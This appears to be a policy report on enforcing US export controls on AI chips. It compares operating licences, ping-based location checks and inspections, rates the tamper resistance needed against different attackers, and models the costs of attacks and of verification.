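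Companies already use some components of an operating licence system. Personal computers commonly refuse to start with unsigned firmware, and Intel On Demand lets customers unlock processor functions by buying a licence. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs, which Petrie thinks was probably harder than licensing because the chip had to detect the type of work. CNAS (2024), citing Wired, describes a November 2023 demonstration in which Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute used an Intel processor's security module to restrict the use of an AI model, but did not lock an AI chip. In April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

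### Eighty days, or five years

Suppose a smuggler diverts a chip on day 10 of a 90-day licence. If nobody renews the licence, the chip can run for another 80 days, about 4% of a five-year working life. If a $30,000 chip loses value evenly over that life, those 80 days are worth about $1,300. They are probably worth more in practice, because a chip earns most while it is new and a buyer might need it for only one training run. Still, few smugglers would risk prison to sell chips for a small fraction of their normal price.

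In both of Petrie's designs, the buyer would get even less. A chip loses the unused part of its current licence when it is powered off, so it would have none of that licence left after shipping. However, the 2024 design lets an owner store several unused licences in advance, so a shell company that had saved four could hand over a year of use with the chip. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

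If the regulator issues one licence at a time, and only after confirming that the chip is where it should be, the length of the licence limits how much use a buyer can get after diversion:

| Length of licence | Most use after diversion, as a share of five years | Renewals per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05% | 1,826 |
| 7 days | 0.4% | 261 |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 61 |
| 90 days | 4.9% | 20 |
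| 1 year | 20% | 5 |

There is little reason to make licences shorter than 30 days. Shortening them from 90 days to 30 already removes most of what a buyer could gain. Daily licences would require 30 times as many renewals as monthly ones, and each renewal could go wrong.

This depends on the regulator confirming the location, because a licence specifies a chip but not a place. Suppose the shell company sends its servers to Shenzhen, keeps an office at the declared address in Malaysia and applies for a renewal every 90 days. The regulator sends the licences to Malaysia, the shell company forwards them, and the chips accept them. The buyer gets 1,816 days of use instead of 80, over 99% of the five years. Requiring a random number from the chip doesn't help, because the shell company can forward that too and nobody is timing the exchange.

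Even without a location check, licences would make the smuggler's customer dependent on the shell company, which would have to stay in business, keep its story consistent and stay off the blacklist for five years. In the Super Micro-linked case, prosecutors announced charges about ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025, and the servers in China are probably still running. With 90-day licences, the regulator could have stopped renewing when the charges were announced, and the servers would have been useless by the summer of 2026.

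### Rules for renewal

Licence renewal could include a timing check. If the chip's signed reply reaches a landmark server fast enough to show that the chip is not in China, the regulator can renew automatically. If the reply is slow or missing, the regulator could grant a short extension, say 14 days, and send an inspector. At a site with no outside connection, renewal could depend on an inspector getting signed replies from a random sample of chips. Petrie (2024) also suggests cutting off any chips that an inspection finds missing.

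Some proposals would lock chips automatically, without an inspector. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of region locking and presents such features as a way to reduce smuggling, not as perfect security. A slow reply to a location check is weak evidence that a chip has moved, so automatic locking would shut down many chips around Hanoi that hadn't moved.

Petrie (2024) would have a regulator decide doubtful cases and the chip maker only deliver the licences, because the maker would be reluctant to refuse its own customers. That is sensible, but anyone who can grant extensions, at the regulator or elsewhere, could help a smuggler, as Liaw allegedly did at Super Micro.

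Refusing renewal would also stop some chips that are where they are supposed to be. When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it restricted the company's new purchases but not its use of chips it already had. With operating licences, BIS could have stopped those chips from running.

Licences would also give the United States more power over a complicit importing government. If that government turned inspectors away, BIS could refuse to renew any licence in the country, and every chip there with a working licence check would stop within 90 days. BIS might never do this, but the importing government would have to consider the possibility.

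### When an honest owner is locked out

A licence renewal can fail for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Petrie (2025) considers a lost network connection, destroyed signing keys and faults in the security blocks. As remedies, the paper proposes licences that last for days, emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device, backup keys in several places, and the same testing that chip makers apply to other circuits.

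Those remedies don't fully cover a power cut. In the 2025 design, every block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power, however recently the owner renewed the licence. After a ten-minute outage, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 new licences before it could resume work. The operator of an isolated site would have to carry random numbers from every chip out to the regulator and bring the licences back. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of such data per chip, and acknowledges that operators may worry that other data could leave with it.

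The 2024 design handles this better because the chip can restart on a stored licence. But a shell company could pass its stored licences to a buyer along with the chips. A reasonable compromise would be to let each chip store one spare licence. A diverted chip could then run for at most one extra period, and an honest operator would have up to 90 days to fix a problem.

### Is it a kill switch?

China summoned Nvidia in July 2025, just after the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the regulator demanded documentation of the backdoor it said the chip contained. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at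 least as much at Washington as at Beijing. He repeated Nvidia's denial and said its chips should never have a kill switch, because one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy made a similar case against the Chip Security Act. American and allied customers use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could exploit it against them too. If the attacker could disable chips used in health care or critical infrastructure, people might die. Older chips could also keep the flaw after the rules had changed. O'Grady cited the Clipper chip. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the feature that gave the government access.

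These objections are much weaker against location verification, since a chip that reports its location keeps running wherever it is. The CAIS Action Fund's fact sheet *The Chip Security Act* makes this point and quotes the bill, which says it may not be read as requiring a mechanism "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". O'Grady's worry had some basis, because the Senate version directed officials to study ways of modifying the functions of illicitly acquired chips. But Reber's post accepts optional software that the user controls, and Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia is making compulsory for overseas neoclouds, can't switch off a GPU.

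Supporters of operating licences can't use that defence, because the licences are meant to disable chips. They can argue that the feature is neither secret nor a way into the chip. CNAS says that on-chip governance needs no hidden monitoring or insecure back doors, and in Petrie's designs the regulator can only grant or withhold permission. Someone who stole the signing keys could keep smuggled chips running but couldn't shut down a hospital's chips. To do that, an attacker would have to block renewals, destroy every copy of the keys or find a flaw in the licence-checking circuits. Petrie (2024) proposes that two-thirds of a group of regulators sign each licence, so that one stolen key isn't enough to issue a licence and one missing regulator can't stop renewals. This answers part of Reber's objection about single points of failure, but a flaw in the circuits would still be present in every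 chip of that design.

Requiring licences only for exported data-centre chips would exempt most American users, but also smugglers like Hsu, whose company bought its chips in the United States. A one-year licence for domestic buyers might be a tolerable compromise. It would rarely inconvenience honest owners, and it would still make a smuggled chip unusable for at least 80% of its working life if someone checked the chip's location before renewing the licence.

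The political objection would remain even with better engineering. Ansari notes that many states will not accept a foreign power being able to disable their computers, and that nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share the decision. China summoned Nvidia over a switch that the company says does not exist, so it would be unlikely to accept a real one in licensed H200s. Other countries might accept one in return for easier access to chips. In December 2024 CNAS proposed exempting chips with approved security and governance features from new export restrictions, which could appeal to Malaysian operators now that they need a US licence to buy. The US government can already refuse their next purchase, and an operating licence would extend its control to the chips they bought under the new terms, for as long as those chips run.

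## Security tests and standards: how much tamper resistance each adversary demands

The tamper resistance a chip needs depends on what the feature does as well as on who holds the chip. A buyer in Shenzhen has little reason to attack a chip that only reports its location, because the chip works just as well offline. If the chip needs an operating licence, the buyer must defeat the lock or lose the use of the chip. A shell company in Malaysia that has sold its chips to China can keep buying only if a device at the declared address still responds to location checks in their place, and for that the company would have to copy the chips' keys.

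### From settings to the laboratory

The cheapest attack is to change settings the operator already controls, such as the switch that turns off attestation in Fleet Intelligence. Any system administrator can do this for free.

Altering the firmware is harder, because a well-designed chip won't run code that its maker hasn't signed. An attacker needs either the maker's signing key or a flaw in how the chip checks signatures. Finding a flaw may take a few skilled people several months, but the attack will then usually work on every chip with the same firmware. The maker can publish a fix, but only honest owners will install it.

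Modifying the circuit board around the chip takes a workshop and a good technician, neither of which is rare in China. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found independent repair shops there that salvage parts from the dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Newer chips expose less data to such a technician. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted even in confidential-computing mode, while the Blackwell generation encrypts both. This encryption protects a customer's data but does not stop an unauthorised owner from using the chip.

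The most demanding attacks involve opening the chip's package and reading or altering the silicon with equipment chip makers use to study failures. Ansari expects only states with specialised laboratories to do this, and argues that even they could not do it to thousands of chips one at a time. Well-funded private groups could still defeat weakly protected security circuits with tools anyone can buy.

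### Two published scales

RAND first published its five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), which rate attackers by their resources, in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them. RAND devised the levels for the theft of AI companies' secrets, so the last column of this table is a judgement about what attackers with the same resources would achieve against a chip.

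| Level | People | Time | Budget | Probable reach against a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Changed settings |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Firmware flaws that others have published, simple board work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | New firmware flaws, board work on many servers |
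| OC4 | 100, with a state's resources | A year | $10 million | Laboratory work on some chips |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A long laboratory search for a class break |

The scale probably understates what attackers with each budget can do to a chip, because RAND's professional hackers start with no access to the organisation they attack, while a smuggler's engineers physically have the chip from the start.

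The other scale, FIPS 140-3, rates the defence. It is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and use them to encrypt or sign. NIST, the US standards agency, defines four increasing levels, and the testing company atsec (2019) summarises their physical requirements. Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or coating, and the module must detect when a cover or door is opened and respond, typically by erasing its keys. At Level 4, this protection must surround the whole module, according to a table from Utimaco (2021). That table covers the previous version of the standard, which Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* says moved to the historical list in September 2026.

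Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped obtain it. Level 2 relies on signs of tampering that someone has to look for. The certificate also concerns how the chip protects its keys, and an attacker who wants free use of a GPU may be able to bypass them. A test for export enforcement would have to check whether anyone can make the chip run without a valid licence, or sign a reply from the wrong place, and FIPS 140-3 covers neither. O'Gara and colleagues suggest routine audits against similar standards written for AI hardware, which seem a better basis for a mandate than the existing certificate.

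### When the owner is the attacker

Most hardware security protects an owner from someone else. A stolen phone has to resist a thief who has one phone and little time. A rented server has to keep a customer's data from other tenants and from the cloud company's staff, and the company would lose business if it were caught cheating. In export enforcement, the attacker owns the chip and may have five years with it in a locked building, spare chips to practise on and, if the authorities approve, help from a national laboratory.

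Attackers also gain an advantage over time. A chip sold in 2026 must resist attack methods that researchers publish in 2030, and its maker cannot change the silicon after the sale.

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who will spend a lot but want to avoid discovery from those who don't care about discovery. A shell company in Malaysia belongs in the first group because discovery ends its supply, while a Chinese buyer of smuggled chips belongs mostly in the second. For Petrie's 2025 design, the main threat is a secret $1 billion project with hardware experts but no state backing that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The paper's more ambitious case is a state that attacks the chips openly.

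### When an attack pays

An attack on a chip has a fixed cost, F, for finding the method and buying the equipment, and a further cost, c, for each chip. If the attacker wants to unlock N chips and gains G from diverting each one, the attack pays when:

F/N + c < G

Black-market prices give a rough value for G. Nvidia's B300 server holds eight Blackwell GPUs. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reports that it cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States in April 2026, a difference of about $56,000 a chip. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* relays later Financial Times figures of $1.1 million and $400,000, or $87,500 a chip. By late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. That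 implies a difference of around $350,000 a chip, although buyers may not have paid the top asking price. Out of these sums, smugglers have to cover shipping, bribes and the risk of prison.

The costs in the next table are invented for illustration, because nobody has published the cost of defeating an operating licence on an AI chip.

| Illustrative attack | Fixed cost | Further cost per chip | Total per chip for 100 chips | Total per chip for 100,000 chips |
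|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firmware flaw that works on every chip | $2 million | $10 | $20,010 | $30 |
| Board work, repeated for each chip | $500,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | $2,005 |
| Laboratory work, repeated for each chip | $10 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,100 |
| Laboratory work that finds a class break | $50 million | $100 | $500,100 | $600 |

At a gain of $87,500 per chip, the firmware flaw and the board work are profitable for both a university that wants 100 chips and a buyer of 100,000, while laboratory work on each chip is profitable for neither. The class break is far too expensive for the university but very profitable for the large buyer. Making it ten times as expensive to find would add only $4,500 per chip for the large buyer. A designer therefore gains much more by ensuring that success on one chip doesn't carry over to the next. At a minimum, this means giving each chip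 its own keys and storing no secret in a chip that would unlock the others.

At November's figure of $350,000, even laboratory work on each chip would be profitable on paper, but time would limit how many chips could be processed. If each chip took two days on a specialised machine, 100 chips would keep one machine busy for 200 days. A laboratory with 50 such machines, working 250 days a year, would need 16 years to process 100,000 chips, by which time they would be worthless. Attacks also destroy some chips. If one in five were destroyed and each had cost $50,000, the losses would add $12,500 to the cost of each surviving chip.

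The gain also varies. B300 servers sold for about 4 million yuan in late 2025, which left a premium of between almost nothing and $20,000 a chip, depending on which US price is right. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attributes the later rise to strong demand and a smuggling crackdown that dried up supply. Better enforcement thus increases what smugglers can afford to spend on attacking the chips that still get through. Petrie's $1 billion project could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, which would have been slightly too much in June but was well worth it at November's asking prices.

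A buyer who already holds a locked chip has spent the purchase price whether or not the chip is ever unlocked. Unlocking it is therefore worth the chip's full value in use, about $137,500 at the June price, and the buyer might pay for an attack that no smuggler would have planned on.

### What testers broke in 2025 and 2026

Independent researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections that attestation depends on. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University did so on current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000, and SecurityWeek reports that this also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation. The same researchers and a separate group had each done something similar on older processors. Another academic team, with physical access to a server, found a method that could let an attacker run unauthorised code on AMD's security processor. In 2026, researchers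 showed that a dishonest cloud company could forge attestation reports on AMD servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

Two more results from 2026 concern Nvidia's GPUs. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes a memory flaw that can let an attacker take over the whole machine. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a later test defeated a protection Nvidia had recommended against such flaws.

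The $1,000 covers the equipment but not the months specialists spent working out how to use it. In the economic test, it counts mostly toward the cost of repeating an attack. A figure this low is a bad sign for any enforcement scheme that trusts the server's CPU, and it supports the IAPS recommendation that the CPU should only relay replies that the GPU has signed.

None of these tests extracted the identity key inside an Nvidia GPU, the secret that signed location checks rely on. This is mildly reassuring, but there has been no export-control feature for researchers to try to defeat. Nvidia's system is also hard for outsiders to examine because it is proprietary and very complex. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the company's confidential computing, had to reconstruct how it works.

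Intel's and AMD's responses to attack research show what they designed their products to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to the Georgia Tech and Purdue work, repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) says the same, and AMD plans no mitigation. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places the attack on its security processor outside the threat model, but AMD released updates against it as an extra precaution. When researchers found a flaw that a cloud company could exploit through software alone, AMD treated it as an ordinary vulnerability and fixed it.

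Nvidia's confidential computing inherits Intel's and AMD's assumptions about attackers, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the security features on GPUs like the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". For the memory flaws, Nvidia advises owners to turn on certain protections, watch the error counts and restrict untrusted software. This is sensible advice for keeping attackers out, but it is useless against an attacker who owns the chip.

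These exclusions are reasonable for products sold to protect cloud customers. But they mean that attestation on today's chips is not evidence that an operating licence could be enforced in a facility controlled by an adversary. To provide that evidence, a chipmaker would have to include physical attacks by the owner in its threat model, design against them and let outsiders try to break the result.

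### Seals, enclosures and inspectors

An alternative is to let the holder break in but make sure an inspector can tell. The inspector might find a broken seal on a rack, a cracked coating over a chip or a gap in a camera's recording. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers tamper-evident enclosures suitable where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. They could be quicker and simpler to build than enclosures that disable the chip, because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

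Enclosures that are hard to reproduce are mainly useful against a shell company because they support the signature test. An inspector can expose a replica by asking it to sign a challenge, but a replica with a copied key would pass. If the company has to break an enclosure to copy the key, it also has to forge an enclosure for each replica the inspector might open.

The inspector has to be harder to fool than the one in the Super Micro-linked case. Avellar notes that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar recommends checking the credentials of everyone present against names submitted in advance. Cameras can watch the racks between visits, but operators can stage or fake video, so cameras are more useful for deciding when to send an inspector than for replacing one.

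False alarms are another reason to prefer tamper evidence to an automatic response such as self-destruction. On H100-type GPUs, a routine repair that permanently switches off a faulty memory channel changes the measurements that attestation checks. NVIDIA warns that genuine chips with older drivers can fail attestation for this reason. An inspector or a repair record can resolve such a case, but if the chip destroyed itself whenever its measurements changed, the repair would destroy a working chip.

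Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Its inspectors aim to ensure that a state's misuse of nuclear material leaves evidence they will find, though they can't physically prevent the misuse. This approach works only if the state admits inspectors. A broken seal on a server smuggled to Shenzhen has no effect, because only the people who broke it will see it. The same is true in any country whose government turns inspectors away.

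*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a hybrid that could help a little here. The chip's key is generated from physical irregularities in its enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. An opened chip could no longer sign, and a verifier abroad would notice without a visit. A holder content to leave the chip offline would lose nothing, so the hybrid must be combined with an operating licence. Where inspectors have no access, the chip itself has to enforce the controls, and tamper resistance matters much more.

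### Chips already sold

Nvidia cannot remotely add an enclosure or a new lock to chips it has already sold, but software can add some functions. *Superintelligence Strategy* classes a firmware upgrade for geolocation as a well-defined technical task, but counts the enforcement of export controls among the problems that have no such neat solution. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list attestation software for the H100 and H200, and for the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia could probably extend its tracking service to honest owners of these chips, but not to holders of smuggled ones.

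Old chips also stay useful longer than their age suggests. In 2026, servers with the five-year-old A100 sold in China for up to 600,000 yuan ($82,000), about three times their price in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. A lock on new chips would push these prices up further. The option of buying an older, unlocked chip would also limit what anyone would pay to defeat the lock.

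The share of unprotected chips could nevertheless fall quickly. For example, if the number of AI chips in use doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, unprotected chips would make up a quarter of the total after two years and about 6% after four. Their number would hardly change in that time. New features can therefore keep future generations of chips out of smugglers' reach, but chips already smuggled will keep running until they fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

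### Matching the protection to the holder

A smuggler with no engineers can sell a locked chip to a buyer who has them, so a lock has to withstand the most capable person who will ever hold the chip. A device key in a detection scheme needs less tamper resistance, because it only has to withstand whoever needs to make the chip appear to still be at its declared address.

| Adversary | Probable RAND level | Protection it calls for | Basis |
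|---|---|---|---|
| Shell-company buyer | OC1 or OC2; OC3 with an insider at the seller | A separate key in each chip and an enclosure that shows tampering, roughly FIPS Level 2, with inspections | Court documents for stickers and replicas; judgement for copied keys |
| Smuggler | OC2 so far, OC3 if the trade required it | Firmware that only the maker can sign, and a lock that resists board work, roughly FIPS Level 3 | Judgement, since no prosecutor has described a smuggler attacking a chip |
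| Final buyer in China | OC3 alone, OC4 with state help | For a licence, FIPS Level 4 or better, with laboratory work needed on every chip | Judgement, since no AI chip with such a lock exists to test |
| Complicit importing government | OC3 to OC5, depending on the country | The same as for the final buyer, with no promise that it will hold | Judgement |

The rating in the smuggler's row may be too low. Company-1 spent enough on its purchases to fund an OC4 operation many times over. Such a group lacks a state's laboratories, legal cover and patience, though it could perhaps buy some laboratory capacity from a private firm. Protection against board work is still a sensible minimum, because the skills to do that work are already for sale in China.

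RAND describes its fourth security level as likely to thwart most OC4 operations, but says only that one could plausibly claim its fifth would thwart most OC5 operations, which are those of the strongest states. A state might also bypass tamper resistance by planting a weakness during design, manufacture or packaging. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than laboratory attacks because it would affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes auditing the finished design, then dismantling a random sample of chips and comparing them with the design. China would find this kind of sabotage difficult while the chips are designed in California and made in Taiwan, but it would be worth an OC5 budget.

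A realistic goal against China is to make each chip expensive to unlock and keep the number of unlocked chips small. No published design can rule out a state laboratory unlocking 100 chips a year for a weapons programme. But a design without a class break (a single attack that works on every chip) could plausibly prevent the laboratory from unlocking enough chips for a 100,000-chip training cluster.

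## Cost models: tracking compared with inspections

Chipmakers pay for most tamper resistance once, when they design the chip, but location checks cost money every year. CNAS (2023) asked which measures could reduce AI chip smuggling cost-effectively. CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* narrowed the options for location checks to physical inspections and ping-based verification, and a companion article compared what the two methods find per dollar spent.

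### Ten million scenarios

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling in each what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. He also said that pings have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use pings, supplemented by a small number of inspections.

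Inspections never outperformed tracking within the range of assumptions CSET chose. Each simulated scenario is a set of those assumptions, so running ten million of them adds no data on real smugglers. A much simpler model, with invented numbers, helps show which assumptions matter in any such comparison.

Suppose foreign buyers hold a million chips at 500 sites, and 50 of those sites have each diverted 400 of their 2,000 chips. Pings flag 45 of the 50 cheating sites and, by mistake, 45 of the 450 honest ones. Inspectors then visit all 90 and find 18,000 diverted chips. If there were no pings and inspectors visited every site once a year, they would find all 20,000. Let L be the yearly cost of the landmark servers and V the cost of a visit. The number of chips found per dollar is then:

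pings: 18,000 / (L + 90V)

inspections: 20,000 / 500V

Pings do better whenever V is more than L/360, so the comparison depends heavily on the cost of the landmarks. Avellar puts the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for developing the firmware, and credits these figures to the 2024 IAPS study. According to that study's summary, however, a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two estimates may assume different numbers of landmarks.

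| Source of the estimate | Landmark cost per year | Pings win if a visit costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Avellar, high end | $12.5 million | $35,000 |
| Avellar, low end | $2.5 million | $7,000 |
| IAPS, $1 million spread over three years | $0.33 million | $900 |

Pings are always cheaper than inspections at the IAPS figure, because sending inspectors from Washington to Johor costs more than $900. Inspections could be cheaper at the figure of $12.5 million a year, because a short visit by two officials might well cost less than $35,000.

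The example favours inspections, though, because it assumes that every site admits inspectors, that they have an accurate list of chips and that no cheat has time to prepare. It also ignores delay. With one visit a year, a diverted chip goes unnoticed for six months on average, while a daily check would show within a day or so that the chip had stopped replying. The landmark network costs about the same however many sites it covers, while inspection costs rise with every new data centre. With 1,000 sites and the same proportion of cheats, the $35,000 threshold falls to about $17,000.

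Inspections look much more cost-effective if officials already know which sites to visit. The main purpose of the pings is to find those sites, which is a good argument for CSET's combination of many pings and few visits.

### Sixty chips

An inspector doesn't have to check every chip at a site. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and the inspector checks n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

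1 − (1 − f)^n

With 5% missing and 60 checked, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The size of the site hardly matters. Sixty checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 1,000, but small gaps take many more:

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |

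The formula treats each check as independent, but smugglers usually take whole servers, so testing all 64 chips in eight servers amounts to only eight independent checks. If 5% of servers are missing, those checks have a 34% chance of detecting that any are gone. Testing one chip in each of 60 servers restores the chance to 95%.

Inspectors also have to draw the sample from the registry. If they pick 60 machines from the racks, they will check only machines that are present and will never find a missing one.

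Advance notice can defeat an inspection. Suppose a site should have 1,000 servers, but 50 of them are in Shenzhen. With two weeks' warning, the operator can borrow 50 similar servers from another company, and an inspector who counts machines or reads stickers will find nothing wrong. Even if the operator can borrow only 40, the share missing falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of detection falls to 45%. Fifty servers are worth about $12 million at the prices in Megaspeed's records, but borrowing them for two weeks would cost far less.

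Signed replies from the sampled chips would expose any borrowed chips, which have the wrong keys. The operator would then need to get the original chips back or, if the registry lists chips only by owner, move registered chips from another of its sites. BIS could prevent such transfers by pinging the company's other sites during the visit, because a server can't reply while it is being moved.

Random return requests have a different weakness because the operator only has to retrieve the diverted chips BIS asks for. If BIS asks for 60 chips and 5% of the operator's chips are missing, on average three of the 60 will be in the wrong country. The operator has up to 48 hours to retrieve those three, which is much easier than bringing back every diverted chip before an inspection. But the buyer would have to be willing to take servers apart at short notice, so the request may still catch many cheats.

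The Chip Security Act is weak on this point. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House committee passed refers to "periodic" on-site audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Commerce could also choose one of the bill's other mechanisms instead of inspections, and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If it chooses inspections, its rules should require short notice, because otherwise the 95% in the table means very little.

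### The IAPS menu

In IAPS's 2026 study, Avellar describes ten ways of verifying compliance, not only location checks. Avellar chose them because they could be introduced within about a year using existing law, technology or institutions. That timeframe excludes operating licences that need new silicon.

| Mechanism | What it checks | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
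| Export documentation checks | Location | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | Location | High | Not invasive |
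| Enhanced customer checks | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power supplied to each customer | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are judgements rather than test results, and the study weighed costs without a formal model. A "high" rating means that shell companies, brokers and well-resourced, state-linked buyers would all find evasion difficult. That rating seems generous for delay-based verification, given the risks from faster lines and compromised landmarks.

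Avellar proposes addressing these weaknesses by combining the methods. Timing checks run continuously, video inspections provide periodic confirmation, and officials visit only high-risk sites or those where something looks wrong. This saves money because the cheapest method covers every connected chip and the most expensive covers only a few. A cheat would also have to defeat several methods at once. If three checks each missed a violation 30% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time.

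The checks often won't fail independently. An insider who deletes 400 chips from the registry defeats all three checks, because nobody will look for those chips. Avellar describes a similar problem in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, and this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. It then began using a much broader range of information about each state. Export enforcement likewise needs customs records, sales records and tips to find chips that nobody declared.

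The last mechanism on the menu has become more useful since Avellar wrote, because BIS now regulates remote access. An auditor would use a cloud company's billing and allocation records to calculate the total number of operations it supplied to each customer:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

BIS's November rule sets its threshold by computing capacity instead, so an auditor would mainly need to know how many chips of each type a customer could use at once. A Chinese customer could rent 300 chips from each of two companies and stay below the threshold of roughly 570 at both. Avellar suggests that cloud companies share information to address this, much as banks do to detect fraud.

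### What honest buyers pay

At the top of Avellar's range, a landmark network covering a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip per year. That is very little compared with the price of a $30,000 chip, but it excludes the work that verification creates for everyone else. An operator has to keep inventories current, explain why any chips fail to respond, and accompany inspectors. If asked to return chips, it also has to remove working ones and mail them, although BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock.

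Exporters would also have more work. Under Avellar's enhanced customer checks, an exporter would collect a high-risk customer's ownership structure, directors, intended use and data-centre addresses, then screen the names against several government blacklists. The Chip Security Act, as CSIS describes it, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Tracking also changes an exporter's legal position. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert them. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. A company that receives a daily list of chips that have failed to report will find it much harder to say it didn't know. This helps enforcement, but it also gives exporters a reason to resist tracking, one they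 are unlikely to mention in public.

Privacy is probably a smaller concern. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks reveal nothing about a customer's models or data, and that chip companies already collect more intrusive information, such as power use and temperature. Customers might still object more to location reports than to this existing collection, because the reports are meant to help the government catch violations.

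False alarms could cost more than any of these. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) were smuggled to China through 2025, a 5.5-fold range. In the example of 500 sites, 50 were cheating and half of the alarms were genuine. If cheating were 5.5 times less common, only nine sites would be cheating, about one alarm in seven would be genuine, and inspectors would spend most of their time at honest companies.

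Regulators can be too lenient or too strict when they respond to anomalies. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which is about treaties, warns that cheats will be less afraid of detection if they can pass off anomalies as faults, but that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. It recommends testing for typical false alarms before deployment and agreeing in advance on how an investigation will proceed. An export rule could include both steps, and an investigation might start with a request for repair records and end with a visit.

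### Lost sales and extra sales

Direct costs matter much less than any effect on sales. If US companies exported a million chips a year at $30,000 each, they would earn $30 billion. A 0.1% rise or fall in those sales would be worth $30 million, more than twice the cost of the most expensive landmark network.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that overseas customers will lose trust in its chips and buy from someone else. Such distrust can arise even without a tracking feature. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the Chinese regulator attributed its claims about the H20 to "US AI experts".

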